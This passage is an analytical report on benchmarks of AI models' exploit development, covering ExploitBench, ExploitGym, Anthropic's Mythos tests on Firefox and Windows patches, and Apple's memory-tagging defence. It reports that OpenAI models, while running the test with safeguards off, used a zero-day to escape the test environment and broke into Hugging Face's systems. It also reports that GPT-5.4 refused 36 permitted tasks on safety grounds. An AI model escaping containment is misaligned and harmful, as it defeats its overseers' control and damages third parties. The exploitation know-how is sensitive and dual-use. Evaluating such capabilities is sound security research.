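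The most striking case is a 2023 bug whose public exploits depended on luck. Lee had once discussed a more reliable approach with the person who wrote the original v8CTF exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used that approach to produce an exploit that works almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee's comment that it did so "cleanly and flawlessly", with no public information about the technique to copy.

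Human experts had thought of the idea but rejected it because of the labour involved, so this isn't evidence that the model invents techniques beyond human reach. An agent that can keep trying for a few hundred dollars changes which plans are worth attempting. Defenders who rate a bug as impractical to exploit may be relying on the work being too tedious for people.

Two other cases are weaker than they first appear. The first is a bug that attackers used in 2024, for which no exploit or detailed report is public. Mythos Preview reproduced it after researchers had tried for a year, but the website's table shows that it built primitives only inside the sandbox, and only with coaching. In all three uncoached attempts, it got no further than reaching the repaired code. The second is another bug from 2024. Brumley credits the model with the first exploit for it on the type of processor found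 in most PCs, but the table shows primitives outside the sandbox and no code execution.

### Older bugs, newer bugs and memorised solutions

All 41 bugs are public, and many have published write-ups, so a model might have learned some of the solutions in training. Randomising the memory layout stops an agent from reusing an address copied from a write-up, but not from remembering the method and working out the new address. Lee and Brumley saw no word-for-word copying, but they say they cannot rule out memorisation.

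A model might succeed by remembering a public exploit. ExploitBench answers this concern partly by noting that some of the bugs have none. Comparing results on bugs with and without a public exploit would be a good test, but the published results don't show which bugs are which. The only bug that clearly has no public exploit is the one that resisted researchers for a year, and Mythos Preview got less far on it than on most. That could be because the model had no exploit to remember, or because the bug is hard, which would also explain why nobody has published an exploit.

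A rougher comparison uses the age of the bugs, since older bugs have had more time to attract write-ups. Of the 41 bugs, 35 have a catalogue number that includes a year. Mythos Preview's best results, with and without coaching, differ clearly when sorted by that year.

| Year in the catalogue number | Bugs | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
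| 2023–2024 | 19 | 19 | 17 | 14 (74%) |
| 2025–2026 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 4 (25%) |

A gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The model may have memorised details of the older bugs, or just a published way out of an older version's sandbox, which would help with many bugs from the same period. V8's developers may also have made newer versions harder to attack. The model was not only repeating memorised exploits, though. One of its four successes on newer bugs was on a bug from 2026, and Cheng and colleagues give 1 January 2026 as the latest knowledge cutoff of any model they tested. The model failed to get outside the sandbox on the other two bugs from 2026.

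Later models have reached the top of the original test's scale. In June 2026 the website ranked models by the average share of the 16 capabilities they reached, with Mythos Preview first at 69 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent, both with coaching. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 78 per cent according to the tracking site LLM Stats, which describes the score as the share of bugs that a model fully exploits, so it may not be comparable. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which under either scoring method means code execution on every bug.

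OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen the bugs in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5 per cent, according to the security company Penligent. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the newer set as an answer to the objection about training data. It is a good answer for the 39 per cent, because old write-ups of those bugs cannot explain that score.

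The drop from 100 to 39 per cent is harder to interpret. Lee and Brumley chose bugs that people had already exploited, whereas OpenAI chose bugs by severity, and a serious bug may still not let an attacker take control. Some of Astra's failures may have been on bugs that no human could exploit either. If so, 39 per cent is closer to the success rate an attacker with a new V8 patch should expect from Astra, and 100 per cent is the rate when somebody has already picked out the promising patches.

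### What a perfect score leaves out

Code execution in V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, which is still confined by Chrome's outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley also ran the exploits in a small stand-alone program that contains V8, and they knew the target's exact version. A real attack has to work inside the full browser, often on a version the attacker has to guess, and carry a payload that does something useful.

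ExploitBench does not measure the ability to find bugs either, because Lee and Brumley have published only results in which the agent is given the patch. Their software can also withhold the fix and the repaired version, so that the agent must find the bug before exploiting it. Running the same models both ways would show directly how much the patch helps at each tier.

In OpenAI's newer test, Astra found two unreported vulnerabilities while working on the 20 patched bugs and used them in an exploit chain. OpenAI does not say what they contributed, but an agent that gets stuck on a patched bug may look for a new one to help it continue. A high score on patched bugs can therefore include some zero-day work.

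## From a crash to an exploit, with defences on and off: ExploitGym

ExploitBench covers one program and always leaves its defences on. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark released in the same month, covers three kinds of target and tests agents with the defences off and then on. It also gives the agents an input that triggers each bug, whereas most earlier tests ended once the agent had triggered the bug.

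According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), two groups separately had the idea of a test of exploitation. Zhun Wang's team at Berkeley, which had built CyberGym, was planning one. Nico Schiller at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had already started a prototype when one of the CyberGym researchers came to give a talk. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later commented on the design and helped run the models.

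### What the agent starts with

The benchmark has 898 patched vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in userspace programs (ordinary software that runs outside the operating system's core) from 161 projects that Google's public fuzzing service tests. Another 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the agent gets the source code, the compiled target, a short description of the flaw and the input that triggers it, but not the patch.

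An attacker in the patch gap usually has the patch but no input that triggers the bug. This may be only a small disadvantage for a strong agent, since Shehada and Qian's agent spent a median of only about $6 getting from the patch to a triggering input on the Android bugs it went on to exploit.

The agent gets one two-hour attempt. To succeed, it must retrieve a newly generated secret that can be read only by running code with forbidden privileges. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned bug. There is no partial credit, so an agent that builds every exploit primitive but runs out of time scores the same as one that gives up immediately.

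The researchers checked the judges against 58 attempts that people had labelled. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, and both times it was wrong, it credited the agent with exploiting the assigned bug when the agent had used another. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview, so that model's count may be slightly too high.

Some of the supplied inputs do not crash the real program. In one case, the input stopped only a debugging version of V8, while the ordinary version reported a harmless error. The fuzzer's report did not fully explain the root cause, so GPT-5.4 first had to work out that the error depended on what kind of object V8 received. It then changed the input so that V8 read past the end of an object. From there it built a way to read any memory it chose and then ran its own commands, in 71 minutes and for $15.80.

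### How many triggers became exploits

With the defences off, the models exploited the following numbers of assigned bugs.

| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (1%) | 54 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 15 (2%) |
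| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 0 | 12 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 0 | 7 (1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

*ExploitGym* describes V8 as substantially harder than userspace software, but mostly because the benchmark has nearly three times as many userspace tasks. The three strongest models solved about the same share of each. V8's defences, which were off here, may explain much of its reputation for difficulty. The V8 bugs may also have been more useful to an attacker than the userspace bugs.

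Every model found kernel bugs harder to exploit than bugs in the other targets. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's heap, so their activity disturbs the memory layout an attacker has arranged. Many kernel bugs also depend on timing, and a kernel crash leaves little information about what went wrong. GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel bugs as Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview did better on the other targets.

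Two hours was too short for the strongest model, Mythos Preview. *ExploitGym* reports that in a separate run with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had 127 exploits after two hours and 204 after six, and was still adding more. The older Opus 4.6 gained little from the extra time, going from 15 exploits to 16. Real attackers have at least days to work on a patch, so the two-hour figures understate what they could do with Mythos Preview.

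Including the longer runs, the models together exploited 239 of the 898 bugs at least once. Nobody knows how many of the other 659 are exploitable, because the benchmark lacks a working exploit for every bug. Some failures also had little to do with difficulty. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a bug was useless to an attacker, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

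GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 for each assigned bug it exploited when failures are included. Calculated the same way, Shehada and Qian's Android exploits cost about $1,560 each with Android's usual defences on, not counting the cost of triggering the bug. The sixfold difference is suggestive, but the agents, targets and time limits all differed.

Newer models have improved more at exploiting bugs than at causing crashes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model exploited more of ExploitGym's bugs than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The card also describes an internal test that gives models about 830 entry points into open-source programs and no hint about any flaw. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and the general-purpose model Opus 5 all caused at least a crash in 79 to 80 per cent of trials. But Mythos 5.1 reached the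 highest grade, redirecting the program's execution, only 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

### Switching the defences on

ExploitGym reran, with standard defences enabled, the tasks each model had solved. It switched on all the defences for each kind of target together, so the results show their combined effect.

| Target | Defences switched on | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | All seven models |
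|---|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace | Random addresses, stack canaries | 107 → 25 (−77%) | 71 → 10 (−86%) | 246 → 37 (−85%) |
| V8 | Random addresses, V8 sandbox | 38 → 17 (−55%) | 27 → 3 (−89%) | 87 → 20 (−77%) |
| Linux kernel | Random addresses, no user namespaces | 12 → 3 (−75%) | 22 → 8 (−64%) | 36 → 12 (−67%) |
| Total | | 157 → 45 (−71%) | 120 → 21 (−83%) | 369 → 69 (−81%) |

The last column counts a bug once for every model that exploited it. Apart from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, only GPT-5.4 exploited any bugs with the defences on, and it exploited three.

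Address randomisation probably accounts for most of the userspace drop. A stack canary is a secret value placed next to a function's return address, and the program stops if an overflow has changed it. Canaries don't protect against heap corruption, which makes up much of the fuzzing service's bug list.

With defences on, Mythos Preview lost a smaller share of its exploits in V8 than elsewhere. An attack on V8 is a JavaScript program, so it can read an address, do a calculation and adjust its next step, while an attack on a program that reads one file and exits has to work without that feedback. The agents also used some published techniques for escaping V8's sandbox, which fits Dullien's argument that a technique for beating a defence can be reused on other bugs.

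Turning off user namespaces can stop an ordinary program from reaching the faulty code at all, so the kernel figures do not only measure how much harder the bugs became to exploit. An agent that fails because it cannot reach the code may have an exploit that would work with user namespaces on.

Some of the drop would have happened without any defences, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time. Mythos Preview's two undefended runs produced 157 and 127 exploits within two hours. Even if all 127 were among the 157, the second run would have missed 30 of the 157, or 19 per cent. The fall to 45 is 65 per cent when measured from 127, instead of 71 per cent from 157. This assumes that the runs were otherwise alike, but an agent with six hours available may work at a different pace.

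The share of difficulty that belongs to the defences depends on how many of the bugs were exploitable at all. For Mythos Preview, the chance of going from a supplied trigger to an exploit that works with the defences on was

$$\frac{45}{898} \;=\; \frac{157}{898}\times\frac{45}{157} \;\approx\; 0.175\times 0.287 \;\approx\; 0.05.$$

Building an exploit without defences cut the number of bugs by a factor of 5.7, and the defences cut it by a further factor of 3.5. If every bug in the benchmark is exploitable, the defences are the smaller obstacle. If only the 239 bugs that some model exploited are exploitable, the first factor shrinks to 1.5, and the defences are a much larger obstacle than building the exploit. The true value of the first factor is somewhere between 1.5 and 5.7, since the models surely missed some exploitable bugs and the benchmark surely contains some that can't be exploited.

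Choosing bugs that people have already exploited raises the success rate considerably. With the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs (9 per cent), even though it had the trigger. In ExploitBench it exploited 18 of 41 (44 per cent) from the patch alone. The gap is also wider because ExploitBench allowed three attempts per bug and ExploitGym did not try the defended version of tasks that had failed before. Still, many of ExploitGym's V8 bugs came from fuzzers, and its agents did better on the ones that people had reported.

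These results with defences on date from spring 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones, 39 per cent of hard ones and none in the top category. Its predecessor scored between 14 and 17 per cent on the first three. Some of the challenges require finding a new bug, so the failures cannot all be attributed to defences.

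### When any bug will do

Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 of the undefended tasks, but the judge accepted only 157 of these captures. In the other 69, the agent had not made real use of the assigned bug. GPT-5.5 captured the secret in 210 tasks, of which the judge accepted 120 and rejected 90.

Usually the agent was studying the assigned bug when it noticed a more powerful flaw nearby, such as weaker checks in related code, and switched to that. Less often, it decided the assigned bug was useless and looked for others by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing the program.

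The official score treats these captures as failures. This makes sense for a maintainer who wants to know how serious a particular bug is, but an attacker who wants control of the program can use any bug that provides it. Counting these captures as successes raises Mythos Preview's rate from 17 to 25 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 13 to 23 per cent, which narrows the gap between the two models. Even these rates may be too low for such an attacker, because the agents spent some of their two hours on the bug they were assigned.

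However, the 69 captures are not 69 zero-days. The targets are old versions of programs, and an agent may have remembered a flaw that maintainers have since fixed. The judge also rejects attempts that merely reproduce a published exploit. One flaw could be enough to solve several tasks, since many involve different versions of the same program. The researchers repeated only the accepted exploits with the defences on, so it is unclear how many of the 69 would still have worked.

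Decipher reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym test with their safeguards off used a zero-day to escape the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the agent also has to choose which bug to exploit. It receives 50 groups of crashes from an old version of Firefox, is told to start from one group, and has to decide which crash is worth developing. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, against the browser's JavaScript engine without the surrounding sandbox. An agent that starts from a poor crash can move to a better one, so this result does not mean that 98 per cent of the crashes were exploitable.

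### Known exploit chains against a new defence

Attackers have had years to develop and publish ways past the defences in ExploitGym. When a defence is new, they have no such methods to start from. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defence that the company introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, after five years of work, and how its own attack team tried to defeat it.

The defence groups memory by purpose, so an attacker has less control over which pieces of data sit next to each other. It also gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to code that presents the matching tag. In the photo album, the overlong caption would run into a neighbouring block with a different tag, and the phone would stop the program immediately. The phone changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which prevents many attacks that use memory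 after its release.

Apple's team tried to adapt exploit chains that attackers had previously used against its devices, but could not rebuild any of them. One memory corruption bug can usually replace another in a chain, but here new bugs did not help because the defence had removed too many of the later steps. The team also listed every way of exploiting recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive the defence, but the few effects that remained were too unreliable to use in an exploit.

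These attackers started with complete exploit chains that had worked on real phones, which is far more than a patch or a crash, but they still could not finish the work the new defence required. According to Apple, when one step breaks, most of the chain is usually useless and the attacker has to start again with entirely new bugs. This is evidence against Dullien's view that attackers can carry much of their work forward, at least when a defence stops the memory corruption itself and not just one technique for exploiting it.

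Apple was testing its own product, though, and it charts six chains without giving the total number or the effort spent on each. The chains' makers had also chosen the original bugs to suit older phones. Apple acknowledges that a few kinds of bug survive, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block. If the album kept a caption and the location of the next picture in the same block, an overlong caption could still overwrite that location without reaching memory with a different tag.

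In May 2026, Calif announced what it believes is the first public memory corruption exploit against the core of macOS with this defence switched on. The exploit gives an ordinary user complete control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. One of the team found the bugs on 25 April, and the exploit worked by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find the two bugs and develop the exploit, but Calif credits human experts with much of the work of getting past the defence.

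This does not contradict Apple's result. Calif's researchers started from two new bugs, found by accident, that happened to allow a way round the tags; they were not trying to repair an old chain. Their attack also requires an existing account on the machine, whereas a spyware chain has to get onto somebody else's phone first.

Calif went from bugs to exploit in six days, well under RAND's median of 22, despite a defence that Apple spent five years building. But Calif had specialists, an AI model and two bugs that suited the job. Someone who starts from Apple's next patch has to work with whichever bug it fixes.

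## One AI model with and without the patch: Claude Mythos Preview

ExploitBench and ExploitGym gave AI agents known bugs, while Calif's researchers started from two new ones. Anthropic has published tests of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with and without a patch. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported what the model had found and exploited with no hint about where any bug was. In June, Xiao and colleagues reported what it could do when it started from a published patch. Using the same model in both avoids a problem with some earlier comparisons, which used one agent to search for bugs and another to exploit them. But the two sets of tests differ in their software, their rules and what they count as success.

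### From 18 Firefox fixes to eight exploits

The first June test used 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Fifteen shipped in Firefox 148 in February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 in March. Unlike ExploitBench, the test did not require that somebody had already exploited the bugs, so the set is closer to what an attacker faces when reading a browser's latest fixes.

In the first stage, the agent had to turn each fix into a file that crashed the old engine but not the repaired one. Both engines ran with sanitizers, as in CyberGym, so a bug could count as triggered even if it would have had no visible effect in ordinary Firefox. Each model had three attempts per bug and needed only one success.

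Mythos Preview crashed the engine for 14 of the 18 bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, crashed it for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview's fastest crash took about 12 minutes. Thirteen of its 14 crashes took 40 minutes or less, and the other took roughly three hours.

Xiao and colleagues also gave three of the models 50 attempts at each bug, because the best of three attempts doesn't show how reliable a model is. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 bugs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. The gap between 14 and 11 therefore understates Mythos Preview's advantage for anyone who wants a result at the first attempt, though reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying.

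In the second stage, the agent received a crashing file from the first stage and had three attempts to turn it into an exploit. To succeed, it had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript cannot reach, which requires running native code. Mythos Preview exploited eight bugs, Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each.

Starting from the patch, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. These times assume that the attacker works on every bug at once. They also add the time of the model's fastest crash to that of its fastest exploit, which came from separate attempts, so a typical run from start to finish would be slower. Even so, 12 hours is much shorter than the 19 days that the median fix in the set was public before the Firefox release that contained it.

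### Windows fixes without the source code

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that let an ordinary user gain more control over the machine. The flaws were from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. The agent worked from the compiled programs and Microsoft's advisories, on a live Windows machine that the researchers had set to crash as soon as a bug touched the wrong memory. A full exploit had to give an ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, the account with complete control of Windows. The graders repeated each attack on a fresh machine, and a second AI agent checked that the attack used the assigned bug.

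Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 with 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. Only Mythos Preview went on to take control, with eight of them.

| Model and target | Patches | Crashes | Exploits | Crashes that became exploits | Patches that became exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox engine | 18 | 14 | 8 | 57% | 44% |
| Opus 4.8, Firefox engine | 18 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 11% |
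| Mythos Preview, Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 8 | 44% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, Windows kernel | 21 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Over both tests, Mythos Preview built eight times as many exploits as Opus 4.8, 16 against two. It triggered only 1.2 times as many bugs, 32 against 26, but it turned half of its crashes into exploits, compared with 8 per cent for Opus 4.8. Nearly all of the difference between the models therefore arose after the crash, in the work that a patch does little to shorten. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that producing a crash was one of the easier steps for these models, although the researchers describe it as "one of the hardest steps" in creating an exploit.

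Opus 4.8 scored zero on Windows, although in several attempts it could read and write kernel memory at will and had found a way to leak the kernel's address. It could not combine these to take control of the machine. Most of that work would have earned credit on ExploitBench's ladder.

The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total, and the eight exploits cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. As on Android, most of the money went on the work after triggering the bug.

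The first Windows crash took 31 minutes, and the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Before that, the researchers had spent about two hours reconstructing the code from the compiled programs. An attacker who ran everything in parallel could have had all eight exploits within a working day of the patches' release. Xiao and colleagues compare this with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates in organisations, which they consider relatively quick. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled machines, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

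They conclude that one person with no special expertise could turn a month's patches into working exploits in a single afternoon. That goes somewhat beyond the results, because Mythos Preview produced no exploit for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and experienced researchers had built the test machines, tools and checks around it. However, an attacker who only wants to take over Windows does not need exploits for all 21.

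### What separates these exploits from an attack

Like ExploitBench, the Firefox test ran against a stand-alone JavaScript engine, so a real attacker would still need another exploit to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits start later in an attack, from a program already running on the victim's machine.

Attackers often combine these two kinds of exploit, using the first to get onto a machine and the second to take it over. Xiao and colleagues did not try this. The Firefox engine in their test ran on Linux, and a sandboxed browser process usually cannot reach as much of the Windows kernel as an ordinary user's program can. The researchers also gave the agent the right fix and did not test the rest of an attack campaign, such as finding victims.

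All of these omissions make the test easier than a real attack, but its limits on effort make it harder. In the Firefox test, each attempt ended after three million tokens, and a determined attacker could use more. A longer attempt might have exploited some of the six Firefox crashes that never became exploits, and others may be impossible to exploit, but nobody has established which are which.

### Microsoft's forecasts and the model's results

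Microsoft gives each flaw it fixes one of four exploitability ratings: exploitation detected, more likely, less likely or unlikely. It gave 14 of the 21 Windows flaws one of the two lowest ratings. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control of Windows through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues argue that Microsoft's ratings are calibrated to human researchers and may need to change.

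The 13 crashes are weak evidence for this. Microsoft rates how likely a flaw is to be used in real attacks, based partly on whether attackers have recently shown interest in similar flaws. Even at the lowest rating, Microsoft accepts that somebody may publish code that triggers the flaw and makes the system misbehave, so a crash is consistent with that rating.

The full exploit is harder to reconcile with the rating, because Microsoft expects an "unlikely" flaw to have limited impact, and SYSTEM access is the most that a flaw of this kind can give. One such case does not refute the rating, since "unlikely" does not mean impossible. A better test would be how all eight exploits divide between the ratings. If the ratings were unrelated to how hard a flaw is to exploit, about five of the eight would fall among the 14 low-rated flaws. Xiao and colleagues do not give the ratings of the other seven.

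The original index came closer to measuring the work that remains after a patch. Microsoft's *Predicting the future* (2008) explained that the company would try to predict whether anyone would release exploit code that worked, or that worked only some of the time. Today's rating combines a technical judgement of how hard an exploit would be to build and how reliable it would be with evidence about what attackers are doing. Cheap AI labour undermines the technical judgement, since "less likely" partly means that an attacker would need expertise or careful timing. Attackers' interest may change much less, because an attacker who already has a reliable way into Windows has little use for more.

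### Why Anthropic tested on unknown bugs first

Before these tests, Anthropic had relied mainly on zero-days to show what Mythos Preview could do. One reason, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that a model may solve an old bug by remembering the solution. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. A flaw nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data, so the model must have found it itself. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic also used zero-days for a practical reason, because no public test of exploit development was hard enough for the model at the time.

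The argument about memory is strong for discovery but weaker for exploitation, because a model can apply a remembered technique to a new bug. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Mythos Preview mostly used well-understood techniques, as most human exploit developers do. Patches newer than the model's training data also avoid the problem of memory, as those for the Windows flaws did.

Zero-days also have a drawback as evidence, because nobody knows how many bugs the model missed. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from the several dozen bugs it found in an operating system, as we can from eight exploits for 21 patched flaws.

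### Searching with no hint

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then took different files, starting with the highest scores. Each agent read the code for possible bugs and ran the program to test for them. If it found one, it wrote a report with an input that triggered the bug. A final agent checked whether the bug was real and important.

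The thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000, found a 27-year-old bug that lets an outsider crash any machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The bug is subtle because it depends on two mistakes that are normally harmless. An attacker can use it only to cause a crash. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. These are the two searches with published costs, and neither produced a published exploit that gives an attacker control.

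Mythos Preview could sometimes both find a flaw and write the exploit. After scanning hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel for several hours, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a server, with no human help after the first request. A security company had shown that the older Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

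In another case, Mythos Preview found a serious bug in virtual machine software but could not produce a working exploit. The software was written in a language that prevents most memory errors. Such languages let programmers switch off the protection where code has to deal directly with hardware, and the bug was in one of those places. An attacker inside a virtual machine could use it to write out of bounds in the host's memory and easily crash the host. A patch would not have helped the model write an exploit, because the model already knew where the bug was and how to trigger it.

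The failure may have had as much to do with the bug as with the model. Carlini and colleagues did not name the software. On the day they published, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a flaw of the same general kind in its Firecracker virtual machine software and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), running code on the host requires extra conditions, such as a custom kernel in the virtual machine. The two descriptions are consistent, but neither company's publication links them.

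The Linux kernel allows a rough comparison between known and unknown bugs in one program. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known memory corruption flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those 40 gave an ordinary user full control. One of these exploits took under a day and cost under $2,000. On unknown Linux bugs, the model built nearly a dozen exploit chains for attackers with an account on the machine, but none that worked over a network. The published walkthroughs may have helped the model with the known bugs. The two exploits the researchers describe in detail also need a permission that is unavailable on most hardened machines.

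The model got further with unknown browser bugs than with patched ones in the June test. Carlini and colleagues report exploits for every major browser, including one that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox. In another case, people worked with the model to build a web page that lets an attacker write to the visitor's operating system kernel. Because the bugs still had no patches, the researchers published only fingerprints of the files. These can later prove that Anthropic had a particular file in April, but not that the exploit in it works.

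### Control of ten fully patched programs

Anthropic's internal search test has a known number of attempts. In April, each model made one run, without a hint, on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The test grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. The top step is a control-flow hijack, which means redirecting the program's execution.

Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades and a handful in the next two, and it reached the top grade by hijacking ten separate programs. All ten were fully patched, so the model used bugs that their maintainers had not yet fixed. Opus 4.6 caused less than half as many crashes in the two lowest grades, roughly 250 to 275, and reached the third grade once. The larger difference is that only Mythos Preview reached the top grade.

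Anthropic repeated the test for the June system card of a later model, Mythos 5, using about 830 entry points with known crashing inputs. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash on 76.7 per cent of these, compared with about 9 per cent in April. Most of that rise probably came from the choice of entry points. Mythos Preview gained at least the ability to write to forbidden memory on 31.1 per cent and hijacked 12 programs. Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash on 61.5 per cent, gained at least the ability to write to forbidden memory on 18.2 per cent and hijacked no programs.

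Opus 4.8 is fairly close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but far behind at taking control, both with and without a patch. This is some evidence that tests on patched bugs measure a skill that carries over to new bugs, at least when the tests require a full exploit.

### The 181 Firefox exploits

The 181 exploits that Mythos Preview built for Firefox 147, a figure from April, came from a test on known bugs, though readers can easily mistake them for zero-days. Early in 2026, Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could also exploit them. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how they gave it the bugs it had found, a stripped-down copy of the JavaScript engine and about 350 attempts with varied hints. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, and five other Claude models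 never did.

The bug that Ben Asher and colleagues analyse was unusually convenient to exploit. It makes the engine treat one type of data as another, and the input that crashed the engine was already close to a useful primitive. In their words, it "does 95% of the work" of building the first two primitives. The model did not have to shape the heap or find a second bug to get past a defence. Someone who has the crashing input for a bug like this has much less left to do than a crash would normally suggest.

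Anthropic then turned the experiment into a standard test, described in the system card for Mythos Preview. The model is given 50 groups of crashes and makes five attempts from each, 250 in all. On a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced its 181 exploits and gained partial control of the processor in another 29 attempts. If the rerun had the standard 250 attempts, the success rate was 72 per cent. The June system card gives success rates of 70.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8, which often gained partial control but rarely completed an exploit.

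Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, even when the agent had started from a different group of crashes. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across the tests with and without them, it exploited four different bugs. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the four, and not reliably. Mythos Preview had about 90 times as many successful attempts as Opus 4.6, but it exploited only four times as many bugs.

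An attacker needs only one good exploit, so it is valuable to be able to pick the best crash from many and turn it into a working exploit most of the time. For predicting what will happen to the next patch, the June test is more useful because its eight exploits used different bugs.

Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two best bugs. Based on a few transcripts, the researchers suspect that the model had recognised these bugs as promising but could not build exploit primitives from them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly once they were gone.

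Anthropic's September system card reports results for two newer models on this test. Mythos 5 came close to the maximum, with 221 exploits in 250 attempts, and Opus 5, a general-purpose model, produced 131.

### How far the comparison is fair

A naive comparison makes the patch look enormously valuable. Mythos Preview took control with 8 of 18 Firefox patches (44 per cent) but with only 12 of about 830 entry points when it had no hint (1.4 per cent), a ratio of about 31. Splitting each rate into the chance of a crash and the chance of control after a crash shows where the ratio comes from:

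$$\frac{8/18}{12/830} \;=\; \frac{14/18}{637/830}\times\frac{8/14}{12/637} \;\approx\; 1.01\times 30.3.$$

The model caused a crash about equally often in both tests. The difference in results arose entirely after the crash, where a patch gives little help, so the patch cannot be the main reason for the difference.

Differences between the bugs probably explain much more. Mozilla had judged the 18 Firefox bugs to be security flaws, whereas the search test counted any memory error as a crash, and most memory errors are of little use to an attacker. The Firefox agents also had three fresh attempts at the exploit after the crash. They had to trigger one particular bug, while the searching agents could trigger any, so the similar crash rates do not show that a patch is useless for triggering a bug.

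Other differences made the unknown bugs look easier than they were. In the search for zero-days, the model could drop an unpromising bug or combine several it had found. An agent assigned to one Windows patch had to exploit that flaw. On the other hand, Carlini and colleagues ran the zero-day exploits they describe against systems with all defences on, while the Firefox engine in the June test had no browser sandbox.

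Costs give another rough comparison. Including failures, the eight Windows exploits cost at most about $2,240 each to get from the patch to control of the system. If only the best bug from the OpenBSD search was useful, then finding an unknown bug costs as much as the whole search. A zero-day exploit would then cost about $22,000, and the work left after a patch would be a tenth of the total. If the search instead produced 40 bugs, all as useful as the Windows ones, each would have cost $500 to find, and the patch would save less than a fifth of the cost of an exploit.

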